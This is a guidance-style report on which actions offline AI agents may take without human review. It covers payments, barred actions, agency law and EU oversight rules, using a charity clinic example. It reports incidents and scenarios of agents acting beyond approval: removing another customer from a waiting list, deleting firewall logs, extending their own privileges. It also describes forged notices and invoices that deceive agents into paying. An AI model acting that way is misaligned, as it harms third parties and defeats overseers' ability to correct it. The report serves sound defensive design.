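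The most serious problem is harm to people outside the organisation, because designers may count only their own losses. In August, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The task succeeded for the user, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions.

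Counting everyone's losses helps, but it may still be unfair. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises Hand's formula for how it treats harm to third parties. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. Suppose that waiting would cost 100 patients 10 euros each, while acting has a 50% chance of costing one patient 800 euros. Comparing totals favours acting, because the expected loss is 400 euros, against 1,000 for waiting. Comparing pairs favours waiting, because one patient's expected loss of 400 euros is greater than any other patient's loss of 10. This is a reason to send an action to a person for review whenever the losses fall mainly on someone who gains nothing from it.

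### Actions to bar outright

Some actions belong on a barred list whatever the result of the calculation. One reason is that an attacker can manipulate the estimates. A forged message might tell clinic A's agent that a delivery will be lost unless it acts within an hour, which makes W look large. In *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, an individual proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Zagarella (2026) warns that anyone who can influence the risk estimate can also lower the level of approval an action requires. A fixed list avoids this because it doesn't rely on estimates. Another reason is to protect the means of correcting other mistakes, whose value is hard to express in euros.

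Payments above a limit and most contracts are obvious candidates. Four other kinds of action deserve a place on the list.

**Deleting records.** Without records, head office cannot find out what went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Clinic A's agent can mark a stock record as replaced and keep the original. Its device needs enough storage for the whole 48 hours so that the agent never has to delete anything to free space.

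**Changing permissions or the scope itself.** If an agent can extend its own authority, its scope does not effectively limit it. The same guidance would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would require an expiry time and a record whenever one agent passes authority to another. At clinic A, the prohibition must also cover changing the device's clock, because setting it back a day would extend a 48-hour scope to 72 hours.

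**Disclosing personal data.** A disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read it. If a local wholesaler asks which patients need insulin most urgently, the agent should give the number of boxes and no names. It is safer still if the agent doesn't have the names. IMDA describes a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3 that works with reference codes while salaries and bank details stay in a separate secure part of the hardware. If a patient needs to go to hospital, their records may have to be sent at once, but the nurse can send them on her own authority.

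**Clinical decisions.** IMDA lists final decisions in healthcare among those that need human approval. Clinic A's agent may record how warm the vaccines became and have them moved, since they can still be either used or discarded afterwards. A qualified person must decide whether they are still safe to use.

Barring the agent from an action can be harmful if it leaves nobody to make an urgent decision. For each barred action that might become urgent, the charity should name someone on site who can take it, or give staff a written procedure. The agent can still prepare the work. Zagarella's proposal has a level between acting freely and waiting for authorisation, in which the agent drafts an action and a person confirms it. Clinic A's agent could compare the contract's terms and have a draft renewal ready for head office when the link returns.

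### A working example from computing clusters

pact is software for configuring large computing clusters and controlling administrators' access to them. It runs a program on each machine, which the documentation calls an agent although it is not an AI model. If this program loses contact with the central log, it can no longer check requests against all the access rules. pact's *ADR-011*, a record of a design decision, sets out what it does instead:

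| Operation | During the outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commands on a stored list | Allowed | They are low-risk and help to diagnose faults |
| Operations that need only a basic check of the user's role | Allowed, using stored roles | Routine work can continue |
| Platform administrators' operations | Allowed and logged | Administrators must be able to act in an emergency |
| Operations that need two people's approval | Denied | The program cannot verify the second person |
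| Operations under complex rules | Denied | The program cannot check the outside information they use |

The designers considered allowing everything but rejected it as a security risk for regulated clusters. They also rejected denying everything, because it would lock administrators out during outages, "which is when they most need access". A third option, storing all the rules on each machine, would not have solved the problem because some rules depend on outside databases that may also be unreachable.

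pact's *ADR-013* explains why the software refuses requests for two-person approval during an outage and does not save them for later. It could not verify the second person, and someone might reuse a saved approval after circumstances had changed. Even in normal operation, a request expires after 30 minutes by default.

Whether an action may be taken without review depends mainly on what the program can check by itself, and partly on how much harm waiting would do. Allowing an action because waiting would be harmful carries the risk of missing a revocation. That risk may be acceptable for the two or three trusted people who hold this role at a typical site, but it would be much harder to defend for an AI agent that might be acting on a forged message.

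*ADR-011* directs blocked administrators to an emergency mode, but *ADR-013* requires two approvers to start that mode on regulated clusters, so administrators there might be unable to start it during an outage. According to pact's *Emergency Mode Design*, the mode does not expand the list of approved commands, but pact's *Admin Operations* states that it relaxes those restrictions. The charity should check that its own emergency procedure can be started during an outage, since one that begins with a call to head office would not work at clinic A.

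AI agents can use pact through a separate interface, but they may not start or end emergency mode. The interface also leaves out some destructive operations, such as restoring a backup. The documents describe a design and give no results from real outages.

### What official guidance requires

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. For moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes a person must also approve. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that high-impact or sensitive actions need human approval, and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses.

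Singapore's list is broader, covering high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything above a limit that the user has set. Payments and outgoing messages count as irreversible, so a strict reading would require approval for every purchase. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Neither document gives a figure for such a limit or includes the drawbacks of waiting among its reasons for requiring approval.

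In an example from IMDA, the company Dayos scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If the engineers were out of reach, the agent could do only the first 60%. The example shows that the method is practical, but Dayos doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes, so we can't judge whether it sorted the requests correctly.

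Both documents are stricter about agents that nobody can reach. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unavailable. The Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that a central service check every request. It also warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system doesn't check it again.

A signed scope can fit IMDA's advice if the charity treats it as approval that a person gave in advance, for named actions and a limited time. IMDA recommends limiting the scope and duration of an agent's authority. The Directorate's central check is harder to reconcile with offline work, because an agent cannot complete it without a connection. If the charity lets its agents act without that check, it should record which actions this covers, why waiting would be worse and who accepted the risk.

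## Setting limits on payments made offline

Money is the hardest common case for an offline agent, because the balance stored on its device may be out of date. Suppose a charity's clinics share an emergency budget in one bank account, and clinic A's device recorded a balance of 6,000 euros just before a storm cut the connection. During the outage, clinics B and C spend 5,500 euros between them. Clinic A's agent then pays 800 euros for supplies. Its device shows 5,200 euros left, but the account is 300 euros overdrawn.

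*Systematization of Knowledge* (Senn, Judmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 designs for digital payment systems. It distinguishes the local information a payer needs to authorise a payment, such as a secret key, from the global information that shows whether the payment is valid. Clinic A's agent has its key throughout the outage, but it cannot see what the other clinics have spent.

If only head office's server fails, the agent may still be able to reach the bank. The bank can check the balance but not whether the charity still wants to buy anything. Clinics can settle a double booking of insulin among themselves, but overspending is harder to put right because the supplier has handed over goods and expects to keep the money.

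### How payment cards work offline

Payment cards have dealt with this problem for decades. Most chip cards follow a technical standard called EMV, which lets a card pay at a terminal that has no connection. Details vary between card schemes, but the usual steps are:

1. The terminal checks a digital signature to confirm that the card is genuine.
2. It compares the price with the floor limit, the amount above which it must ask the card's issuer (usually a bank) for approval. It also sends some smaller payments online at random, so a thief cannot rely on staying under the limit.
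3. The chip reads its own counters, which record how many payments it has approved offline, or their total value, since it last reached the issuer.
4. Below a lower limit, the chip approves the payment offline. Above that limit, it asks for an online check. If the terminal cannot connect, the chip may go on approving payments up to an upper limit, and then it refuses.
5. When the card next reaches the issuer, the issuer checks the account and can reset the counters.

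Suppose an issuer sets the lower limit at 100 euros and the upper limit at 150. A thief who keeps the card offline can spend at most 150 euros, even if the account is empty. The chip can approve payments without checking the balance because the limits cap the loss if the account doesn't have enough money.

Shops accept offline payments partly because they know in advance who will bear a loss. If the terminal followed the procedure and the chip approved the payment, the issuer usually pays. A shop that skips a required online check usually bears the loss. Some airlines accept this risk when they store card payments during a flight and submit them after landing. Where nearly all terminals have a connection, card schemes have often cut the floor limit to zero.

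### Double spending

An issuer can absorb the occasional overdrawn account, but double spending, in which a payer gives the same digital cash to two people, is a more serious problem. The payer may try this by copying the cash, which is stored on their own device. The second payment fails online because a central record shows that the money has already been spent, but an offline payee can't check that record.

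*Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel, 2026) describes several ways to double-spend. A payer can tamper with the wallet software so that it signs a second payment, clone the whole wallet, or roll the wallet back to its state before the first payment. A rollback can also happen by accident. If clinic A's device crashes and the nurse restores yesterday's backup, any balance or spending counter in that backup returns to yesterday's value.

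**Prevention by trusted hardware.** The balance and the payment software can be kept on a chip that even its owner cannot read or alter. *Intrinsic Value Modules* (Fathi and Rahimi, 2026) describes how two such chips could exchange money. The payee's chip creates a single-use number and sends it with a payment request. The payer's chip checks the request, subtracts the amount from its own balance and only then signs a certificate for that payee, amount and number. The payee's chip adds the money to its balance and never accepts that number again.

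The payer's chip subtracts the money first, so an interruption can lock the money but cannot duplicate it. If the payee's chip breaks during the transfer, the money may stay locked because nobody can prove that the payee never received it.

The protection fails completely if someone extracts a key, copies the chip's contents or rolls them back. Fathi and Rahimi don't claim that existing hardware can resist all of these attacks. Guiraud and colleagues cite several successful attacks on secure chips and warn that in most cases the manufacturer could double-spend on a potentially devastating scale.

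Even with perfect hardware, designers face what Guiraud and colleagues present as a choice of two properties out of three: offline payment, no double spending, and the ability to recover money from a lost device. Suppose a flood destroys clinic A's device with 500 euros on it. To refund the money, the issuer has to trust that the device is gone and that nobody will spend the original 500 euros as well.

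**Detecting and punishing cheating afterwards.** In the late 1980s, the cryptographers David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor devised digital coins that keep an honest payer anonymous but expose one who cheats. In simplified form, each coin contains the payer's identity number, split many times into two random parts. The number 25 might appear as 11 + 14, and again as 32 − 7. At each payment, the payee picks one part of every pair at random, and the payer reveals it. The payee learns nothing about the payer's identity from only one part of each pair.

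If the payer spends the coin again, the second payee makes a new random choice and will almost certainly pick the other part of at least one pair. When both payees deposit the coin, the bank adds the two parts and gets 25. For a coin with n pairs:

chance that a double spender escapes detection = 1 ÷ 2^n

With 20 pairs, the chance is about one in a million.

The bank only discovers that a coin has been spent more than once after the payees have handed over their goods. A payer who spends one 50-euro coin at 40 shops leaves 39 of them, or their banks, with a total loss of 1,950 euros. If the payer stole the device, the bank identifies its owner instead of the thief. Penalties also can't deter an AI agent that has no money of its own to lose, so they have to fall on the organisation that runs it.

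Limits on holdings and spending reduce what a successful fraud can take. *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions* (Michalopoulos, Mack and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on ordinary smart cards. The chip enforces a maximum balance, a maximum for each payment and a maximum total. When the card synchronises with the bank, the bank resets or changes these limits and can examine the card's log for signs of fraud if the rules require it. Payments took less than five seconds.

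The design assumes that an attacker may control the wallet app on the phone. The app can request a payment, but only a bank's terminal can load money or synchronise the card. An AI agent should have no more power over its limits than this app.

The same chip enforces the limits and protects the balance, so an attacker who breaks it can get around both. Limits also apply to each device separately. An attacker who breaks 1,000 cards that can each spend 100 euros may cause a loss of 100,000 euros, and more if the broken chips no longer enforce their limits. Fathi and Rahimi note that an offline device can't check whether another device's certificate has been revoked. An expiry date on each certificate at least limits how long an attacker can use a broken card.

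### The limits proposed for the digital euro

The digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money, would combine all of these protections. The European Parliament's text (2026) requires certified hardware and software for offline payments. It aims for no more double spending or counterfeiting than with cash, while recognizing that prevention will sometimes fail.

The proposed digital euro law does not specify an offline limit in euros. Within six months of the law's entry into force, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority would recommend maximum amounts for each offline payment and for each person's offline holdings. The European Commission could then set limits. If the offline holding limit differed from the one set to protect financial stability, the lower would apply. Crypto Valley Journal's *EU Council clears the way for digital euro* reports that the European Central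 Bank (ECB) has studied overall holding limits of 500 to 3,000 euros per person. Those figures are not specific to offline money.

The digital euro law is not final. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reported in November that negotiations had ended without a deal, with payment costs and access for people under sanctions among the open questions. Freshfields' *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026) reports that the ECB plans to start a pilot in the second half of 2027 and could issue the currency as early as 2029. In the pilot, users should be able to spend money they have received offline before any of the devices reconnects, according to GeekRadar's *The digital euro's offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026). This makes the money more useful, but could also let counterfeit money pass through several people before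 anyone notices.

India already has limits in force. In December 2024, the Reserve Bank of India allowed people to keep up to 5,000 rupees (then about 55 euros) in UPI Lite, a phone wallet for small payments, and to spend up to 1,000 rupees at a time.

Three details of the Parliament's text matter for an organisation like the charity:

- Companies, charities and other legal persons generally could not hold digital euros, except for incoming payments for up to 24 hours and during severe network disruptions. Clinic A therefore could not load a device in advance. The EU's member governments would leave more of this to the ECB, according to Freshfields.
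- Banks would not keep records of individual offline payments, and the device would store them only if the user asked. A charity would need that setting switched on, or it could not tell what its agent had bought.
- The Commission could raise offline limits for up to three months during a severe disruption, if a member state asked. A device that was already offline would not hear about the increase.

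The last rule is compatible with the principle that an outage should never widen what an agent may do, because people examine evidence of the disruption and decide whether to raise the limit. Cutting one device's connection would not be enough to let it spend more.

### How an agent differs from a card

The charity can apply much of this to its agents. It should put the limits where the model cannot change them, limit both single payments and their total, and store the counters where restoring a backup cannot reset them. It should also agree with its suppliers in advance who bears the loss if a payment later fails.

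Resetting an agent's spending counters requires more care than resetting a card's. Suppose clinic A's agent may spend 200 euros per outage, and the link returns for a few seconds five times during the storm. If each contact reset the counter, the agent could spend 200 euros in each of six periods, or 1,200 euros. The counter should reset only after head office has reviewed the payments.

The larger difference is that a card makes no decisions. A person chooses the shop, sees the goods and presents the card. An agent may choose the payee and decide what the payment is for, so someone can deceive it about both. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists problems including a weak connection between what the user intended and what the agent pays for, and misuse of an agent's valid authority.

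Suppose a delivery driver gives clinic A an invoice with a forged notice that the usual wholesaler has changed its payment details. The agent reads the notice and pays the new account. The agent has authority to pay, the money exists and the amount is within the limit. Trusted hardware would stop the agent from spending the same money twice, but it would not prevent this theft. Under the Parliament's text, an offline payment is final as soon as the money reaches the payee's device.

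The agent's pre-approved scope needs to limit payees and purposes as well as amounts. It can list each approved supplier with the account or key that identifies it, and a check outside the model can compare every payment with that list. The agent could still buy 50 unnecessary boxes of gloves from an approved supplier, so the scope should also list permitted goods, with a maximum price and quantity for each. Some online systems already compare payments with a signed statement of the user's intentions, such as the mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

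Physical presence helps too. The Council of the EU defines an offline digital euro payment as one made "in physical proximity". A thief would have to come to the clinic or send someone, and the nurse could check that the goods had arrived before the agent paid.

An agent can also spend much faster than a thief carrying a stolen card from shop to shop. It might make 100 small payments in a minute, or split a 150-euro purchase into three payments of 50 because the full amount exceeded its limit. The gate should therefore count payments over time and add up what each payee has received. If the three clinics' agents use the same model, one forged notice may deceive all of them.

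Most agent payment products do not solve the problem of paying offline. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, gives agents restricted payment credentials, but Zhang and colleagues note that each payment still goes through the card network for authorisation.

### Which payments to allow

The safest source of money is a reserved fund, which head office sets aside for a single agent before the outage. The agent can trust this balance because nobody else can spend from it. The scope should specify how the shared budget is divided. However, clinic B cannot use money reserved for clinic A, even if clinic A never needs it.

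The charity could keep the reserve on a prepaid card or pay it to an approved wholesaler as a deposit. The card works in more places, if the terminals there accept it offline. The deposit protects better against deception, because a forged invoice cannot redirect money that the wholesaler already has. But the charity may lose the deposit if the wholesaler goes bankrupt.

Small capped payments can come from the shared account without a separate reserve for each clinic. The charity might allow its agents to buy listed goods from known shops for up to 50 euros at a time and 200 euros per outage. These payments could overdraw the account, so the charity needs to know the most that its agents could spend together:

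largest possible total = number of agents × spending limit for each

For three clinics, this is 600 euros. If the charity's other spending never takes the account below 600 euros, the agents cannot overdraw it. As long as the gates work, 600 euros is also the most the charity could lose if someone deceived all three agents.

Other payments should always wait for a person with authority, even if the amount is small.

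An offline agent cannot look up a new payee or ask head office whether it is genuine. A known supplier with a new account number counts as a new payee, because changing a supplier's bank details is a common method of fraud.

An agent that pays on credit has no balance that can run out, so its spending has no natural limit. The charity also owes interest and may have accepted conditions that nobody there has read.

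An agent that sends money abroad while offline may be relying on outdated exchange rates and sanctions lists, and a mistaken payment is usually harder to recover from another country. The European Parliament's digital euro text would require payment providers to check their users against EU sanctions at least once a day and whenever the sanctions change. After 36 hours offline, clinic A's copy of such a list would be too old to meet that standard.

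An offline agent that trades shares or currencies would be using old prices, and these can change within seconds. If it trades with borrowed money or certain derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another price), the loss can exceed the original stake. An investor who needs protection during an outage can place an order with a broker beforehand, such as an order to sell if a price falls below a set level. The broker's systems still have current prices and can carry out the order without the agent.

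A payment can also fail halfway, leaving the agent unsure whether the supplier received the money. The agent should keep counting that amount as spent and not pay again until someone has confirmed whether the money arrived.

### Whether to bar offline payments altogether

Salas's rule, under which a disconnected agent only queues its proposals, would bar all these payments. There is a good case for this, because an outage removes the bank's fraud checks and head office's supervision, giving a thief with a forged invoice a reason to cut the connection before submitting it. Many purchases can wait 36 hours. A complete ban is also easier to enforce and test than a list of payees, goods and limits. Card schemes' move to zero floor limits suggests that they too prefer an online check when one is available.

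A ban on offline payments can be expensive when a small purchase would prevent a large loss. A charity whose vaccine refrigerator needs a 40-euro fan could lose 4,000 euros of vaccines by waiting for the connection to return. Staff may also get around the ban by paying with their own money or borrowing a colleague's card, with no limit and no proper record.

The charity can compare the losses from offline payments with the cost of banning them. Suppose, using invented figures, that clinic A's agent loses its full 200 euros in one outage out of 20. The average loss is then 10 euros per outage, and a ban is cheaper only if the delays it causes cost less than that. This calculation supports small, capped payments for urgent needs, but not the payments that should always wait, because the charity cannot set such a low maximum loss or check the facts for those.

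Whether the agent should be able to pay also depends on who is at the site. While a nurse is at clinic A, the charity can ban the agent from paying and still avoid most of the delay. The agent finds the right fan and checks the price, and the nurse pays with a card that has the same 200-euro limit. She can look at the goods and may recognise the shopkeeper, which makes some kinds of deception harder. Letting the agent pay makes more sense at an unstaffed site, or at night, when nobody else could buy the part in time.

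## Deciding which legal acts must wait for a person

A spending limit controls how much money leaves an account, but not what the agent commits the account's owner to pay later. Clinic A's agent, with 200 euros to spend, could agree to a 20,000-euro supply contract without paying anything that day. It could also accept an insurer's offer or give up a right to complain without spending anything. These are legal acts because they change somebody's rights or duties, and head office may be unable to undo them when the connection returns. The law differs in detail between countries, but the main principles are widely shared.

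### How one party's act binds another

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An AI agent is usually not an agent in this sense, so "representative" is a clearer word for a human agent. A representative can bind the principal through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law, defines the first two. A representative has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take it. If head office tells its purchasing manager that she may spend 1,000 euros a month, she has actual authority to place an 800-euro order. She can lose that authority without hearing from head office if circumstances change so much that she should realise head office would no longer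 agree.

Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the representative has authority. If head office introduced the manager to a wholesaler as the person who handles orders and never mentioned her limit, a 1,500-euro order probably binds the charity too.

Ratification is later approval of an act done without authority. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the standard definition, under which the act takes effect as if done with actual authority. DeMott's *Ratification* adds that the principal can ratify alone, by expressing assent.

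### Why head office cannot simply cancel

Suppose head office withdraws purchasing permission in the second hour of the outage, and clinic A orders 400 euros of supplies from its usual wholesaler in the tenth. If a human representative placed the order, it probably binds the charity. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect only when the representative has notice of it. Even then, apparent authority continues for as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the representative still has permission. The wholesaler probably can, because it has filled similar orders for months and nobody has told it of a change.

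Head office can mark the order as unauthorised in its own records, but this doesn't remove the wholesaler's right to payment. The wholesaler may already have delivered the goods or turned away another buyer. Head office can use any cancellation right in the contract or ask the wholesaler to release it from the contract, perhaps for a fee.

Before the link returns, head office can also telephone the wholesaler and explain that clinic A, which it cannot reach, is no longer allowed to place orders. The wholesaler could not then reasonably rely on a later order from the clinic. The charity should also tell regular suppliers the limits of each agent's scope beforehand, because a limit they don't know about gives the charity little protection against them.

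### The ship's master who could not reach the owner

Long before radio, shipping law dealt with representatives who were out of contact. A captain who reached a foreign port with a damaged ship and no money for repairs could borrow through a bottomry bond. This loan was secured on the ship and sometimes its cargo, and was repaid only if the voyage succeeded. Under a doctrine called agency of necessity, courts also let the captain pledge or sell the cargo in an emergency, even though he had been appointed by the shipowner and not by the cargo's owners.

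In *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), the Court of Appeal traced the doctrine through older English cases. The judges in an 1863 case reasoned that something had to be done and nobody present had authority to decide. If the master could contact the owners and expect an answer in reasonable time, he had no power to decide for them.

As communications improved, masters could use the doctrine less often. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the judges considered the distance between Sweden and England and the time before repairs were complete, and held that the master should have consulted the cargo's owner. In *The City of Chester*, an American case, a letter from Tarragona would have reached the shipowner in Italy in five days, and the master could also have sent a telegram. The judge held the loan contract invalid.

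Lenders bore much of the risk. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Julia Blake* (1883), a ship's master had pledged cargo to pay for repairs, although the cargo's owner could have recovered it and sent it on by another ship for far less. The court refused to enforce the pledge against the cargo, holding that lenders must inquire and judge, at their own risk, whether the owner would or should have agreed.

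The 1990 case concerned the *Choko Star*, which ran aground in an Argentine river with a cargo of soya beans and sunflower seeds. Its master hired a salvage company to refloat it. The Court of Appeal held that the contract could bind the cargo's owners only if:

1. the ship needed salvage help;
2. the master could not reasonably contact the cargo's owners or get their instructions;
3. he acted in good faith in the interests of the cargo; and
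4. the particular contract was reasonable.

The salvage company objected that having to check whether the master had tried to contact the owners might discourage rescuers from helping. The judges acknowledged that a wider rule might be better but declined to create one.

An international salvage convention of 1989, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Pollution) Act 1994* (1994), gives the master authority to make salvage contracts for the owners of the ship and of the property on board. He no longer has to show that he couldn't reach them, so Conventus Law concludes that the convention removes the need for agency of necessity in these contracts. The convention also allows a contract to be annulled or modified if danger led someone to accept unfair terms, or if the payment is far too large or small for the work.

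The convention is a better model for AI agents than the old doctrine. For one kind of contract, it sets a rule on the master's authority that everyone can know beforehand, instead of leaving the question to be argued afterwards, and it still allows unfair terms to be corrected later. The charity can do much the same by showing its suppliers the agent's scope in advance.

The charity should not rely on the doctrine of agency of necessity. An outage doesn't create an emergency, and head office can still be reached if the nurse has a satellite phone. The agent should try every available channel and record each attempt. The four conditions are still a useful checklist for an emergency playbook, which is a pre-approved sequence of steps for a foreseen situation.

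English law is more generous to someone who claims only the cost of looking after another person's goods. The UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) discusses the *Argos*, which reached Le Havre with a cargo of petroleum during the Franco-Prussian War. The port was full of munitions and had banned flammable cargoes, so the master took the petroleum back to London. The shipowners recovered their charge for the return voyage. On the same principle, a wholesaler left holding clinic A's insulin could keep it cold and bill the charity for reasonable costs without the agent's agreement.

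### Contracts made by software

Under the Restatement, any "person" can ordinarily act as a representative. Kleinberger's US textbook (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot, even if it serves as an intermediary. The law treats such programs as tools, but they can still form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can do so even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions.

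The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same view in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which covers AI systems explicitly. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it in December 2024, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text meant to make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt. Four of its rules matter most during an outage:

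- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it (Article 5).
- Unless the parties have agreed another procedure, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected (Article 7).
- The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it (Article 8, which is optional for countries).
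- Using an automated system does not excuse anyone from following the law (Article 10).

Suppose clinic A usually orders 50 boxes of gloves and its agent orders 5,000. Under Article 8, the wholesaler probably could not hold the charity to the order, because the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake. If the agent orders 80 boxes, the wholesaler has no reason to suspect a mistake. The rule therefore does not protect the charity from plausible errors, which an agent with outdated stock figures is more likely to make than absurd ones.

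An AI agent may also expose the charity to more risk than an employee would. If a nurse with no purchasing role orders from a supplier that has never dealt with the charity, the charity can usually refuse to pay, because head office did nothing to suggest that she had authority. If the AI agent places the same order, the Model Law treats the order as the charity's own action. UNCITRAL starts from the position that businesses bear the risk of what their automated systems do.

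A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to reverse an automated contract. In 2017, software at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine lost access to outside market prices, and few orders remained on the exchange. A trading firm, B2C2, had programmed its software to quote 10 bitcoins per ether if it lacked market data. That was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system automatically bought ether from B2C2 at this price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

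In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, which said that completed trades were irreversible. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader would have recognised the error at once. Article 8 might help someone in Quoine's position more than the majority's test did, since it also covers what the other party should have known.

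Courts and legislators have also rejected the defense that the software itself was responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed about refunds by its chatbot, and dismissed the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law concerns an agent that had lost its connection, but an outage is unlikely to strengthen that defense.

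The parties can reduce the uncertainty in their contract. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law confirms that a contract may require human involvement in an action. The charity could agree with its wholesaler that no order above 500 euros binds either side until a named person confirms it. That term would protect the charity even if the check on the agent's device fails.

### Human oversight during an outage

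A contract that software makes unsupervised can be valid even if the charity broke another law by allowing it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

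These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses, such as hiring and prioritising emergency patients, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only orders gloves is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks patients for emergency care would be.

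Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They distinguish systems that need a person's approval before a serious action from systems that run by themselves while a person watches and can step in. During an outage, the first kind cannot take those actions, and staff soon notice, but the second kind keeps running with nobody watching.

If the only person who can stop a high-risk system is at head office, a 36-hour outage arguably leaves it without the oversight the Act requires. The nurse's switch would solve much of this problem if it stops the agent safely and she has the training and authority to use it. Courts have not yet decided how much oversight is enough when the connection is down.

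The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds a stricter rule for decisions about people. Article 22 generally gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even when a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

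Suppose clinic A has one box of insulin left and two patients need it. The agent can tell the nurse how much is left and when the next delivery is due, but the nurse or a doctor must choose who receives it. A head-office review 36 hours later cannot undo the other patient's missed treatment.

### Sorting legal acts

Besides applying the general tests for acting without review, designers need to ask whether a legal act preserves or removes the charity's options. For example, telling an insurer about a loss preserves a claim, while accepting a settlement ends it.

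Suppose head office's server fails for 36 hours while clinic A's mobile connection keeps working. The clinic's agent can reach insurers and suppliers, but not anyone who can approve its actions. A faulty refrigerator has spoiled 4,000 euros of medicines.

| Legal act | Example | Default while approval is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A one-year lease on a new refrigerator | Wait, except for small orders on terms head office has already accepted |
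| Settling a claim | The insurer offers 2,500 euros to close the claim | Wait |
| Giving notice | The policy requires a report of the loss within 24 hours | Send notices that preserve a right, and hold those that end a contract |
| Filing by a deadline | An appeal against a fine is due in 20 hours | File only with authority granted beforehand and any signature the rules require |
| Waiving a right | A supplier asks the clinic to accept a late delivery without complaint | Wait |

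The agent should be able to report the loss because doing so costs almost nothing and the charity can withdraw the claim later. It should give only facts it can check, such as the time and temperature, and not guess who was at fault. UNCITRAL's guide treats notices as actions with legal effect, so the insurer could rely on an inaccurate one.

The settlement should wait even if the insurer says its offer expires that night. By accepting, the agent would give up the remaining 1,500 euros and perhaps claims nobody has discovered yet. If the offer lapses, the charity still has its original claim.

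It is easy to waive a right by accident. Under the UN convention on international sales, a buyer who discovers a defect and does not report it within a reasonable time loses the right to rely on it. If an agent accepts a warm box of vaccines without reporting the problem, the charity could lose its refund. The agent should have a prepared message that describes the defect and reserves all the charity's rights.

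### When a deadline falls during the outage

Deadlines are the hardest case because a right can expire while the agent waits. One apparent solution is to let the agent file an appeal in the 20th hour and have head office ratify it when the server returns in the 36th.

The charity's approval may come too late. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission had asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear a case without the required approval from the Solicitor General, who represents the US government there. He approved the filing more than 120 days after the 90-day deadline had passed. The court held that his approval did not make the filing valid, because by then he could no longer have filed the case himself. If late approval counted, he could extend the deadline whenever he liked. On the same reasoning, the charity's approval would come 16 hours late.

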